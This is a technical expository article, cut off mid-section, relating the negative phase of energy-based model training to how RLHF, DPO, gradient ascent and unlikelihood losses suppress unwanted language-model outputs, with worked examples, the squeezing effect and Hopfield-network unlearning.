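# What negative-phase sampling in energy-based models teaches about suppressing unwanted model behavior

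## Energy-based models, language models and the two halves of the training gradient

An energy-based model assigns every possible output a number called its energy, and lower energy means higher probability. The idea comes from statistical physics, and examples include Hopfield networks, Boltzmann machines and some neural networks that generate images. One part of training makes the data more probable, while an opposing part, called the negative phase, makes the model's own samples less probable.

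Language models, the systems behind chatbots, go through a similar-looking process once they have learned to predict text. Developers sample or collect outputs they do not want, such as insults, false claims or passages copied from the training data, and adjust the model to make them less likely. If the two processes are closely alike, decades of experience with the negative phase should carry over, including knowledge of how it fails. Sampling may never reach some of the bad regions, poor samples can bias the gradient, and probability taken from one bad output can end up on another.

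### Energy and probability

Write $y$ for an output and $E_\theta(y)$ for its energy, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The probability of $y$ is

$$p_\theta(y) = \frac{\exp(-E_\theta(y))}{Z_\theta}, \qquad Z_\theta = \sum_{y'} \exp(-E_\theta(y')).$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by $Z_\theta$, the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to one. For continuous outputs, $Z_\theta$ is an integral instead of a sum. The probabilities depend only on differences in energy, because adding the same constant to every energy multiplies the numerator and $Z_\theta$ by the same factor. If one output's energy is 1 lower than another's, it is $e$ (about 2.7) times as probable.

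Energy-based models are attractive because almost any function can serve as the energy. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, point out that this flexibility makes inference require much more computation. The extra computation comes from the partition function $Z_\theta$, which has a term for every possible configuration. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has $2^{784}$ configurations, roughly $10^{236}$. Computing the exact probability of one image is therefore infeasible, though comparing the probabilities of two images takes little computation.

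### Where the two terms come from

Maximum-likelihood training looks for the $\theta$ that makes the data as probable as possible. For a single data point,

$$\log p_\theta(y) = -E_\theta(y) - \log Z_\theta.$$

To improve $\theta$ by small steps one needs the gradient of this expression, the direction in which it rises fastest. The first term contributes $-\nabla_\theta E_\theta(y)$. The second takes two applications of the chain rule:

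$$\nabla_\theta \log Z_\theta = \frac{1}{Z_\theta}\sum_{y'} \nabla_\theta \exp(-E_\theta(y')) = -\sum_{y'} \frac{\exp(-E_\theta(y'))}{Z_\theta}\, \nabla_\theta E_\theta(y') = -\sum_{y'} p_\theta(y')\, \nabla_\theta E_\theta(y').$$

The last step is the important one. The fraction $\exp(-E_\theta(y'))/Z_\theta$ is the model's own probability for $y'$, so the derivative of an impossible sum has turned into an average over outputs drawn from the model. Writing $\mathbb{E}$ for an average and taking all the data together,

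$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{data}}[\log p_\theta(y)] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{data}}[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(y)].$$

A step along this gradient lowers the energy of the data (the positive phase) and raises the energy of whatever the model currently produces (the negative phase). Both terms appear in Cho's lecture notes, *Machine Learning* (2025). Similarly, *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues, 2020) calls data points positive samples because training increases their probability, and the model's outputs negative samples because training decreases theirs.

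Without the negative phase, training could lower the energy of the data by lowering every energy by the same amount, which would leave all probabilities unchanged. The negative phase raises the energy of outputs sampled from the model, and the two phases cancel when the model produces an output exactly as often as it appears in the data. Even a good output therefore loses probability if the model produces it too often, because the negative phase takes no account of quality beyond what the data reflect.

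For example, suppose a model has only three possible outputs, A, B and C, and its parameters are their three energies. The gradient for each energy is then the model's probability for that output minus the output's share of the data. A makes up three quarters of the data, B makes up one quarter and C never appears, but the model starts with half its probability on C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
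| Share of the data | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Energy before the step | 0 | 0 | −0.693 |
| Probability before the step | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Change in energy (step size 1) | −0.50 | 0 | +0.50 |
| Energy after the step | −0.50 | 0 | −0.193 |
| Probability after the step | 0.427 | 0.259 | 0.314 |

C is a spurious mode, a region to which the model gives substantial probability though the data give it none. One training step cuts its probability from 50 to 31 per cent. B's energy does not change, but B becomes slightly more probable because all outputs share the normalizer $Z_\theta$, which has shrunk from 4 to 3.86. The upward push on C's energy equals C's current probability, so it weakens as C becomes less probable.

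### Sampling with Markov chains

We can add up the negative phase by hand for three outputs, but for $10^{236}$ we have to estimate it from samples. Every training step changes $p_\theta$, so each step needs fresh samples. The standard tool is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which builds a chain of outputs by making a small random change to each one to get the next. The rules for these changes make the chain follow the model's distribution in the long run.

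In the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, the general recipe, the sampler proposes a change from the current output $y$ to a nearby $y'$. If the proposal is as likely in one direction as in the other, the sampler accepts it with probability

$$\min\{1,\ \exp(E_\theta(y) - E_\theta(y'))\}$$

and otherwise stays where it is. Moves to lower energy always go through, and moves to higher energy sometimes do. $Z_\theta$ cancels out of the rule, which is why the method works at all. Gibbs sampling, a special case, redraws one variable at a time given all the others. That is too slow for large images, and there researchers mostly use Langevin dynamics, which shifts the whole image down the energy slope and adds noise:

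$$y \leftarrow y - \tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\nabla_y E_\theta(y) + \varepsilon \cdot \text{noise}.$$

Here the gradient is with respect to the image, with the parameters held still, and $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the step.

Cho explains that a chain converges to a unique stationary distribution, one that a further move leaves unchanged, if such a distribution exists and the chain can get from any state to any other in a finite number of steps. The samplers above are designed to make this distribution $p_\theta$, though Langevin dynamics with a finite step only approximates it. These conditions don't determine how long convergence takes. A chain mixes quickly if its state soon depends very little on where it started, and slowly otherwise.

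The usual problem is slow mixing. If two valleys of low energy are separated by a ridge 20 units higher, a Metropolis–Hastings sampler accepts a step from the valley floor to the top of the ridge with probability $e^{-20}$, about one in 500 million. Smaller steps still have to climb the same ridge. The chain can reach the second valley in principle, but it never does in a training run of ordinary length. Nijkamp and colleagues note that Langevin dynamics, like most MCMC methods, has difficulty moving between separate modes. The starting point therefore matters a great deal. Some researchers start their chains from random noise, some from the samples of the previous training step, and some from the data, as in contrastive divergence.

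If the chain in the three-output model gets stuck, so that it samples A and B in the right proportions but never reaches C, the estimated negative phase contains no C and the energy of C does not change. The estimated gradient reaches zero, and training stops, when the ratio of A to B is three to one, as in the data. C still has 46 per cent of the probability at that point.

### Language models as chains of softmax choices

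A language model avoids the impossible sum by construction. It works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it gives a response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ to a prompt $x$ the probability

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before position $t$. Each factor is a softmax over the vocabulary: the network computes a score $z_v$, called a logit, for every token $v$, and

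$$p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_{v'} \exp(z_{v'})}.$$

This is the energy formula with the logit as negative energy and a small partition function at every step. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models (2019)* contrasts this with a model that assigns one energy to a whole sequence. That model needs a sum over all sequences, whereas normalising each step automatically normalises the product of the step probabilities. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ responses of 100 tokens, but computing the exact probability of any one of them takes 100 sums of 100,000 terms, which is routine.

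Sampling also becomes easy. The model generates the first token by sampling from its softmax, appends it, samples the second given the first, and so on until the response ends. This gives an exact, independent sample from $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ without running a Markov chain until it mixes. Dai and Du describe this as trading the energy for the sampler. Each logit has to account for everything that might follow the token, which is complicated, and a large network learns to approximate it. In return, sampling and maximum-likelihood training are both exact. They are exact only for a given prompt, though, and someone still has to choose the prompts.

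The two-term gradient survives inside each step. If the next token in the training text is $w$, then

$$\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(w \mid x, y_{<t})}{\partial z_v} = \mathbf{1}[v = w] - p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[v=w]$ is 1 for the observed token and 0 for all others. The first term raises the logit of the observed token. The second lowers every token's logit in proportion to its current probability, and the computer works it out in full, so ordinary language-model training has a negative phase with no sampling error at all.

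### Three ways to train on bad outputs

**Reinforcement learning.** After this first stage, developers often train the model against a reward $r(x,y)$, a score for each response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback the score comes from a second network fitted to people's choices between pairs of responses. The usual objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

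Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$ over the trained model's own responses, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference.

The gradient of the reward term follows from the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

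This is the policy-gradient formula ("policy" is the field's word for the model that chooses the outputs). The average of $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ over the model's own outputs is zero, since the probabilities always sum to one, so one may subtract from the reward any baseline $b(x)$ that does not depend on the response:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[(r(x,y) - b(x))\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

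The baseline does not change the average gradient, but it can make the estimate much less noisy. Cho derives the expected reward for the prompt as a sensible baseline. With this choice, a single update lowers the log-probability of a sampled response if it scores below the prompt's expected reward. Replacing $r$ with $r - \beta \log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$ includes the penalty.

The whole objective has a known optimum:

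$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

So the ideal end point of this training is an energy-based model with an intractable partition function $Z(x)$ for every prompt. The formula also shows that suppressing a response under this objective never reduces its probability to zero. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response whose reward is lower by 1 becomes about 22,000 times less likely relative to its competitors than it was in the reference model.

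**Direct preference optimization.** Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to pursue the same optimum without a separate reward network and without sampling during training. Their method, DPO, starts by solving the last equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

They then assume, with the Bradley–Terry model of choice, that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\log Z(x)$ drops out of the difference. Putting the model in training in place of $p^*$ gives the loss for one pair:

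$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

A step that reduces this loss moves the parameters along

$$\beta\, \sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big],$$

where $\hat r = \beta \log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$ is the reward that the model implicitly assigns. The bracket pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down. The factor in front starts at $\beta/2$, because the model and its reference are then identical, and shrinks towards zero as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. It seems to matter: in the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

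In the standard method, developers sample both responses from the reference model and have people label them once, before training begins. The rejected responses are therefore off-policy, meaning they don't come from the model as it is being trained. Developers often reuse public preference datasets generated by someone else's model, which makes the mismatch larger. For that case, Rafailov and colleagues suggest reducing the mismatch by first fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses and using the result as the reference.

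**Gradient ascent on a text.** The bluntest method needs neither a reward nor a pair. Ordinary training on a text $y$ reduces the loss $-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$. To make the model less likely to produce that text, one reverses the sign and takes steps of size $\eta$ in the opposite direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta \sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}).$$

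Developers can use this when a model has memorised something it should not repeat. The formula has no term that raises the probability of any particular alternative, so where the lost probability goes depends on the network. Developers also have to decide when to stop, because a log-probability can fall without limit and the push on the logits does not fade as the text becomes improbable. By contrast, the unlikelihood loss, $-\log(1-p)$, flattens out as $p$ approaches zero.

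## How closely suppressing bad outputs matches the negative phase

Reinforcement learning, DPO and gradient ascent on a text use different formulas to make some outputs less likely. To compare them with the negative phase, it helps to leave the algorithms aside and ask which way the parameters have to move to make a whole set of bad outputs less probable. Call the set $B$. For a given prompt it might contain every response that insults the user. Its total probability is $P_\theta(B) = \sum_{y \in B} p_\theta(y)$, leaving the prompt out of the notation, and the gradient of the logarithm is

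$$\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(B) = \frac{1}{P_\theta(B)} \sum_{y \in B} \nabla_\theta p_\theta(y) = \sum_{y \in B} \frac{p_\theta(y)}{P_\theta(B)}\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y).$$

The fraction $p_\theta(y)/P_\theta(B)$ is the probability of $y$ given that the output is bad. So the gradient is the average of $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)$ over the model's own bad outputs. One can estimate it by sampling from the model and averaging over only the samples that fall in $B$.

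Now write the same thing with energies. Let $\mathbb{E}_B$ be the average over the model's bad samples and $\mathbb{E}_p$ the average over all its samples. Since $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y) = -\nabla_\theta E_\theta(y) + \mathbb{E}_p[\nabla_\theta E_\theta]$, a step that lowers $\log P_\theta(B)$ moves the parameters along

$$-\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(B) = \mathbb{E}_B[\nabla_\theta E_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_p[\nabla_\theta E_\theta].$$

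Suppressing bad outputs raises their energy, just as the negative phase raises the energy of negative samples. It also lowers the average energy of the model's own samples, whereas maximum-likelihood training lowers the energy of the data.

In the earlier three-output model, one step of maximum likelihood changed the energies of A, B and C by −0.50, 0 and +0.50. If C is the only bad output, a step of the same size to lower $\log P(\text{C})$ changes them by −0.25, −0.25 and +0.50. C's energy rises by the same amount, and its probability falls from 50 to 32 per cent, but A and B now rise equally, from 25 to 34 per cent each. The update no longer includes the information that A should be three times as common as B.

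There is one case in which the match is complete. Let $G$ be all the outputs outside $B$, and suppose a developer samples from the model, throws away the bad outputs and fine-tunes on the rest by ordinary maximum likelihood. The filtered samples are the data, and the usual two-phase gradient becomes

$$-\mathbb{E}_G[\nabla_\theta E_\theta] + \mathbb{E}_p[\nabla_\theta E_\theta] = P_\theta(B)\,\big(\mathbb{E}_B[\nabla_\theta E_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_G[\nabla_\theta E_\theta]\big),$$

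because the average over all samples is a mixture of the averages over $B$ and $G$. Splitting $\mathbb{E}_p$ in the same way in the formula for suppression gives

$$-\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(B) = (1 - P_\theta(B))\,\big(\mathbb{E}_B[\nabla_\theta E_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_G[\nabla_\theta E_\theta]\big).$$

Pushing down the model's own bad samples gives a gradient in the same direction as maximum-likelihood training, including its negative phase, on a dataset of the model's own acceptable outputs. The two gradients differ only in length.

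### Why the push fades as bad outputs become rare

The difference in length matters a good deal in practice. Suppose the reward is −1 for an output in $B$ and 0 for anything else. The expected reward is $-P_\theta(B)$, so reinforcement learning follows the gradient of $P_\theta(B)$ itself and not of its logarithm:

$$\nabla_\theta P_\theta(B) = P_\theta(B)\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(B).$$

The extra factor $P_\theta(B)$ makes the average update shrink as bad outputs become rarer. Suppose a single number $u$ controls the probability of a bad output through $P(B) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, and training follows the gradient in very small steps. Descending $\log P(B)$ makes the probability fall exponentially, so going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 takes about 4.6 units of training time. Descending $P(B)$ makes it fall roughly in inverse proportion to training time, and the same drop takes about 9,900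 units. Reducing the probability by another factor of 100 takes another 4.6 units in the first case and about 990,000 in the second.

Each bad sample still receives a strong push, but bad samples turn up less and less often. When one output in 10,000 is bad, a batch of 1,000 samples has a 90 per cent chance of containing none, and if all the rewards in a batch are equal, a baseline equal to their average makes the reward part of the update exactly zero. Dividing by $P(B)$ would restore the logarithmic gradient in theory, but finding each bad response would still take 10,000 samples on average. Experiments on language models have measured a plateau of this kind.

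An energy-based model has the same limitation, since the upward push on C's energy equaled C's probability. In that respect, ordinary reinforcement learning resembles the negative phase more closely than gradient ascent on a fixed text does. The fading of this push is less worrying in an energy-based model, where the aim is to match the data's frequencies and a region with a probability of one in a million hardly affects the fit, but a developer who serves a billion responses may care very much about an output that rare.

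### Samples, labels and balance

Most problems in the negative phase of energy-based models come from Markov chains that have not mixed. A language model samples exactly from its own distribution, so the bias of short chains has no literal counterpart when developers sample from the current model and use the samples immediately.

Dai and Du describe most methods of training energy-based models as using the same gradient with different choices of negative sampler $q$. Maximum likelihood uses $q = p_\theta$, and a sampler that differs from $p_\theta$ changes the gradient. This view also applies to language models, without requiring Markov chains. If the bad samples come from $q$, the update averages over $q$'s bad outputs, which may not be the ones the model produces.

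Old samples are the mildest departure from sampling the current model. Reinforcement-learning systems commonly generate a large batch and take several steps on it, so after the first step the samples come from an earlier version of the model. Persistent contrastive divergence has a similar lag because it continues its chains from one update to the next. Samples borrowed from another model or from human writers can be much further off, and may not include a bad output that only this model produces. Truncation removes outputs more systematically. Many developers sample only from the most likely tokens, such as those covering 95 per cent of the probability. This excludes rare tokens that might begin a rare bad response, so users who later sample without the cut-off can get outputs that were never sampled in training.

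The standard correction is to reweight the samples, multiplying each one's contribution by $p_\theta(y)/q(y)$. This makes the average correct as long as $q$ gives some probability to every response the model can produce. But each weight is a product of per-token ratios, so if the model's probability for each token is just 5 per cent higher than the sampler's, a 100-token response gets a weight of about 130. A few such responses can dominate the estimate, so developers often cap the weights, which brings back some of the bias.

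Wang, Che and colleagues (2022), in *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better*, built a negative phase in the strict sense into a model that generates text token by token. They started from the fact that a softmax gives the same probabilities if one adds a constant to every logit, so the overall level of the logits is free to carry other information. They used it as an energy for the text so far. The combined model is

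$$p_\theta(x_k, x_{<k}) = q_\theta(x_{<k})\, \frac{\exp(z_{x_k})}{Z_\theta},$$

where $q_\theta$ is the ordinary autoregressive model, $x_{<k}$ is the text before position $k$ and $z_{x_k}$ is the logit of the next token. Its negative phase calls for samples from $p_\theta$, which are hard to get. Wang and colleagues drew them from $q_\theta$ instead and weighted each one by the sum of the exponentiated logits after its prefix, divided by the average of that sum over sampled prefixes. No Markov chain is involved, but the estimate now depends on how well a finite batch represents that average. Their aim was not to suppress harmful text. They wanted the model to train on its own output as well as on human text, so that small errors during generation would not compound.

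A second difference is how bad outputs are identified. Maximum likelihood compares the model's samples with the data, so it lowers the probability of a spurious mode even if nobody has noticed it, provided that sampling reaches it. Suppression lowers the probability only of outputs that a person or a classifier has put in $B$. If the classifier misses a kind of bad output, those outputs go into $G$, and the formula above lowers their average energy along with that of the good outputs. Better sampling does not help, because every sample of a missed output is treated as good, however often the model generates it.

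Finally, maximum likelihood training reaches equilibrium when the model matches the data, and if training pushes an output's probability too low, the positive phase raises it again. Suppression alone has no such equilibrium. The length of the gradient of $\log P_\theta(B)$ includes the factor $1 - P_\theta(B)$, which approaches one as the bad outputs disappear, so this factor does not weaken the push. Minimizing $P_\theta(B)$ instead gives a push that fades but never reverses. Since all outputs share the network's parameters, continued suppression can keep disturbing unrelated text after the bad outputs have become rare. Something else has to balance it, usually either a penalty for moving away from the reference model or training on good examples.

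### The balanced optimum as an energy-based model

The penalty supplies it in a particularly clean way. The earlier formula for the optimum, $p^*(y) = p_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)/Z$, follows from rewriting the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\!\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{p_\theta(y)}\right] = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p^*).$$

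The first term on the right does not depend on $\theta$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best possible model is $p^*$. Comparing $p^*$ with the definition of an energy-based model gives its energy directly:

$$E^*(y) = -\frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \log p_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

An output has low energy if it scores well and the reference model gives it high probability. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, stress that this form of the energy comes from the objective, not any particular algorithm, so it applies equally to reinforcement learning and DPO. The equivalence is exact at the optimum, which a real training run may not reach.

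It would be easy to conclude that the language model is the energy-based model in training. In fact the energy $E^*$ is fixed from the start by the reward and the reference model, and training changes only the sampler. Dai and Du call this arrangement variational inference: one fits a distribution that is easy to sample from to an energy that is not. Their gradient for the fit is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[(E^*(y) + \log p_\theta(y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\big],$$

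where $b$ is a baseline. Putting in the formula for $E^*$ and reversing the sign gives the policy gradient with its KL penalty, up to the constant $\beta$. So reinforcement learning from human feedback does the job that MCMC does in an energy-based model, and it pays the cost once, during training, instead of for every sample.

This has two consequences for suppression. First, the KL divergence in the last objective averages over the trained model's samples, so it penalizes the model more for producing outputs that $p^*$ makes unlikely than for leaving out some that $p^*$ makes likely. Dai and Du note that samplers fitted in this direction tend to miss some modes. A model can therefore learn to avoid bad outputs but lose much of its variety. Second, if the reward network gives a high score to a bad response, that response is a spurious mode of $p^*$, and successful training moves probability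 towards it. Sampling exposes the mistake, but it does not correct the energy unless people label the samples and refit the reward. Some researchers have derived preference training as a form of contrastive divergence, which treats the reward as what is learned and restores the negative phase.

The optimum also sets a standard for where the lost probability should go. With a reward of −1 on $B$ and 0 elsewhere, $p^*$ raises the probability of every output outside $B$ by the same factor, so their relative frequencies stay as they were in the reference model. A gradient step usually redistributes probability quite differently.

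### One step on four tokens

In a simplified example, a language model has just produced "The film was" and only four tokens can follow: "good" with probability 0.50, "fine" with 0.30, "long" with 0.15 and "vile" with 0.05. The developers want the model to produce "vile" less often, so they take one step of size 1 on the logits to lower its log-probability.

From the softmax gradient, the logit of "vile" changes by $-(1 - 0.05) = -0.95$. Each other token's logit rises by its own current probability, so "good" gets +0.50, "fine" +0.30 and "long" +0.15. Multiplying the old probabilities by the exponentials of these changes gives 0.824, 0.405, 0.174 and 0.019, and dividing these by their sum, 1.423, gives the new probabilities. The table compares them with the KL-regularised optimum for a reward of −1 on "vile" with $\beta = 0.75$, which lowers "vile" to the same level, and with two variations.

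| | good | fine | long | vile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| KL-regularised optimum | 0.519 | 0.311 | 0.156 | 0.014 |
| One step lowering log p of "vile" | 0.579 | 0.285 | 0.122 | 0.014 |
| One step lowering log p of "good" | 0.324 | 0.433 | 0.186 | 0.056 |
| One unlikelihood step on "vile" | 0.505 | 0.300 | 0.149 | 0.047 |

At the optimum, each of the three acceptable tokens gains about 4 per cent of its original probability. After the gradient step, only "good" has gained, and its gain of 0.079 is more than twice the 0.036 that "vile" lost. "Fine" and "long" have also lost probability, although nobody penalised them.

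Penalising the most likely token gives a much better result. The probability of "good" falls from 0.50 to 0.32 and all the others rise, though "fine", which was already more likely than "vile", still grows by more (44 per cent against 12).

The unlikelihood loss, $-\log(1-p)$, has the gradient $\frac{p}{1-p}\nabla \log p$. For "vile" the factor $\frac{p}{1-p}$ is 0.05/0.95, so the step is 19 times shorter and the probabilities change much less. The direction is the same, so "fine" and "long" still lose a little (to 0.2997 and 0.1487). With very small steps, both losses would take the logits along the same path at different speeds, and would reach the same distribution once "vile" had fallen to a given probability. The unlikelihood loss does not move the lost probability to better tokens, but it limits the damage because its gradient shrinks as the token becomes rare, so other terms in the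 training objective can outweigh it.

### The squeezing effect

What decides whether an unpenalised token gains? For a small step that lowers $\log p_k$, the log-probability of another token $j$ changes in proportion to

$$p_j - \Big(\sum_i p_i^2 - p_k\Big).$$

The first $p_j$ is the rise in the token's own logit, and the bracket is the average rise over all tokens, which the softmax subtracts. A token gains probability only if its current probability exceeds the bracket. For a penalty on "vile", the bracket is 0.365 − 0.05 = 0.315, so "good" gains but "fine", which is just below 0.315, does not. For a penalty on "good", the bracket is 0.365 − 0.50 = −0.135, so every other token gains.

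*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) gives the general result, which Ren and Danica Sutherland proved for a softmax classifier with fixed features. The penalised output always loses probability, and the most likely of the remaining outputs always gains. Among the others, likely outputs tend to gain and unlikely ones tend to lose. Fewer outputs gain when the distribution is more peaked, and this gets worse the less likely the penalised output was to begin with. Ren and Sutherland call this pattern the squeezing effect.

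These tendencies come from the bracket. The sum of squares is large for a peaked distribution, and subtracting a small $p_k$ barely reduces it. Language models often give one token most of the probability. If that token has a probability of 0.9 and the penalised token has 0.001, the bracket is at least 0.809. No other token has a probability that high, so every token except the favourite becomes less likely. If all tokens are equally likely, the bracket is zero and the other tokens share the gain evenly.

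Ren also offers the intuition that, because the softmax divides by the sum of all the exponentiated logits, one way to reduce a token's probability is to increase that sum. Raising the highest logit increases the sum most for a given change, because the exponential function is steepest where it is largest. This lowers the token's probability effectively, but it is a poor way to choose what people should read instead.

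This also explains why off-policy bad examples are riskier than on-policy ones. A rejected response that someone else wrote will often contain tokens to which the model already assigns low probability, and the push on the logit of such a token is $1 - p_k$, close to its maximum. The model's own samples tend to have higher probabilities, so they match the "good" row of the table more often than the "vile" row. This difference holds only on average, since a model does occasionally sample an unlikely token.

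The result covers one step, one context and a network whose features do not change. Ren looked for the effect in real language models of up to about 3 billion parameters by tracking the log-probabilities of many kinds of response during DPO. After ten epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, DPO with the same learning rate made almost all of them fall quickly, even for strings of random English words that resembled neither the preferred nor the rejected responses. To find out where the probability had gone, Ren took the most probable token at each position along the preferred response and tracked those tokens as a sequence, whose log-probability kept rising. The sequence need not be sensible or even grammatical, because each token is chosen to follow the preceding words of the preferred response rather than the preceding tokens of the sequence.

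An intervention supports the explanation better than the curves do. Ren first fine-tuned the model on both the preferred and the rejected responses, and then ran DPO. The first step raised the rejected responses out of the very low probabilities where squeezing is strongest. As expected from the theory, other responses then lost probability more slowly during DPO, and the log-probability of the most likely tokens dropped when DPO began. The extra fine-tuning may also have changed other things, such as how varied the model's answers were, so this does not isolate squeezing perfectly.

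DPO includes a positive example in every pair, which ought to solve the problem for a single token. If one step raises "fine" and lowers "vile" by equal amounts in the same context, the changes to all the other logits cancel, and the probabilities of "good" and "long" shrink by the same factor. But Ren points out that responses are longer than one token. If the preferred response begins "I think" and the rejected one "I don't", the second word of each follows the same text. After that the contexts differ, so the cancellation becomes weaker and the squeezing can build up along the sequence.

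Ren tested this on a toy model that predicts each token from the one before it, with a vocabulary of 16. Training on positive sequences alone made the predicted distributions flatter. Adding negative sequences of the same length, with the same step size, made them more peaked, even though all the sequences were random. Positive examples raise the probability of the tokens they contain, which vary from example to example, while negative examples in a given context all tend to raise the probability of the token that is already most likely.

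There is some disagreement about how much of this is inherent in preference training. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that take images as well as text, attributes the squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers to which the model already assigns low probability. The DPO loss is then small, but its built-in weighting often doesn't shrink the gradient from the rejected answer enough. On this account, the problem is the unregulated push against these answers rather than the use of preferences. This fits the arithmetic above, in which the softmax determines the direction the probability moves and the weighting determines how far. A method that gives less weight to already improbable answers should therefore do less harm.

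The balance also seems to change during training. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits the DPO gradient into its positive and negative parts and describes experiments that removed the negative part early in training or the positive part later. The researchers concluded that the negative part restrains the positive part at first, and that the positive part later restrains the negative one. If that holds more widely, good examples matter most towards the end of a run, when the rejected answers are already improbable and squeezing is strongest.

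## Unlearning false memories in Hopfield networks

Physicists encountered the need for good examples decades before chatbots existed, in a much simpler model. In *‘Unlearning’ has a stabilizing effect in collective memories*, Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer (1983) let a small network settle from random starting points and made each state it reached slightly less stable. This is the earliest case of sampling a model's unwanted states and making them less likely. Because the model is so simple, later researchers could measure how much unlearning it can take before the procedure does harm.

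### How the network stores patterns

A Hopfield network has $N$ neurons, each in state +1 or −1, and a symmetric weight $J_{ij}$ between every pair. The neurons update one at a time. Each takes the sign of its total input:

$$s_i \leftarrow \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij}\, s_j\Big).$$

An update never raises the energy $E(s) = -\tfrac12 \sum_{i \neq j} J_{ij} s_i s_j$, so the network always settles in a state where no single flip would lower the energy. To store $P$ patterns $\xi^1, \dots, \xi^P$, one sets the weights by Hebb's rule:

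$$J_{ij} = \frac1N \sum_{\mu=1}^{P} \xi_i^\mu \xi_j^\mu, \qquad J_{ii} = 0.$$

Two neurons that agree in most of the patterns get a positive weight, and two that usually disagree get a negative one.

If the network is in the state $\xi^1$, the input to neuron $i$ is approximately $\xi_i^1$ plus interference from the other patterns. For random patterns, the interference has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{P/N}$. When the load $P/N$, the number of patterns per neuron, is small, the input nearly always has the same sign as $\xi_i^1$, so the pattern is stable. A network that starts from a damaged copy of a pattern then usually settles in or very near the original, which is why physicists use it as a model of memory. *Demolition and Reinforcement of Memories in Spin-Glass-like Neural Networks* (Ventura, 2024) explains that the network reproduces patterns with a few errors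 below a load of about 0.138, or 138 patterns for 1,000 neurons, and cannot retrieve them above it.

### States that nobody stored

Even well below the limit, the network has stable states that match none of the patterns. Let $m_\mu = \frac1N \sum_i \xi_i^\mu s_i$ be the overlap between the current state and pattern $\mu$, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for unrelated states. Fachechi, Agliari and Barra (2018), in *Dreaming neural networks*, write the energy in terms of these overlaps. Up to a constant, it is

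$$E = -\frac N2 \sum_\mu m_\mu^2,$$

and the input to neuron $i$ is approximately $\sum_\mu m_\mu \xi_i^\mu$.

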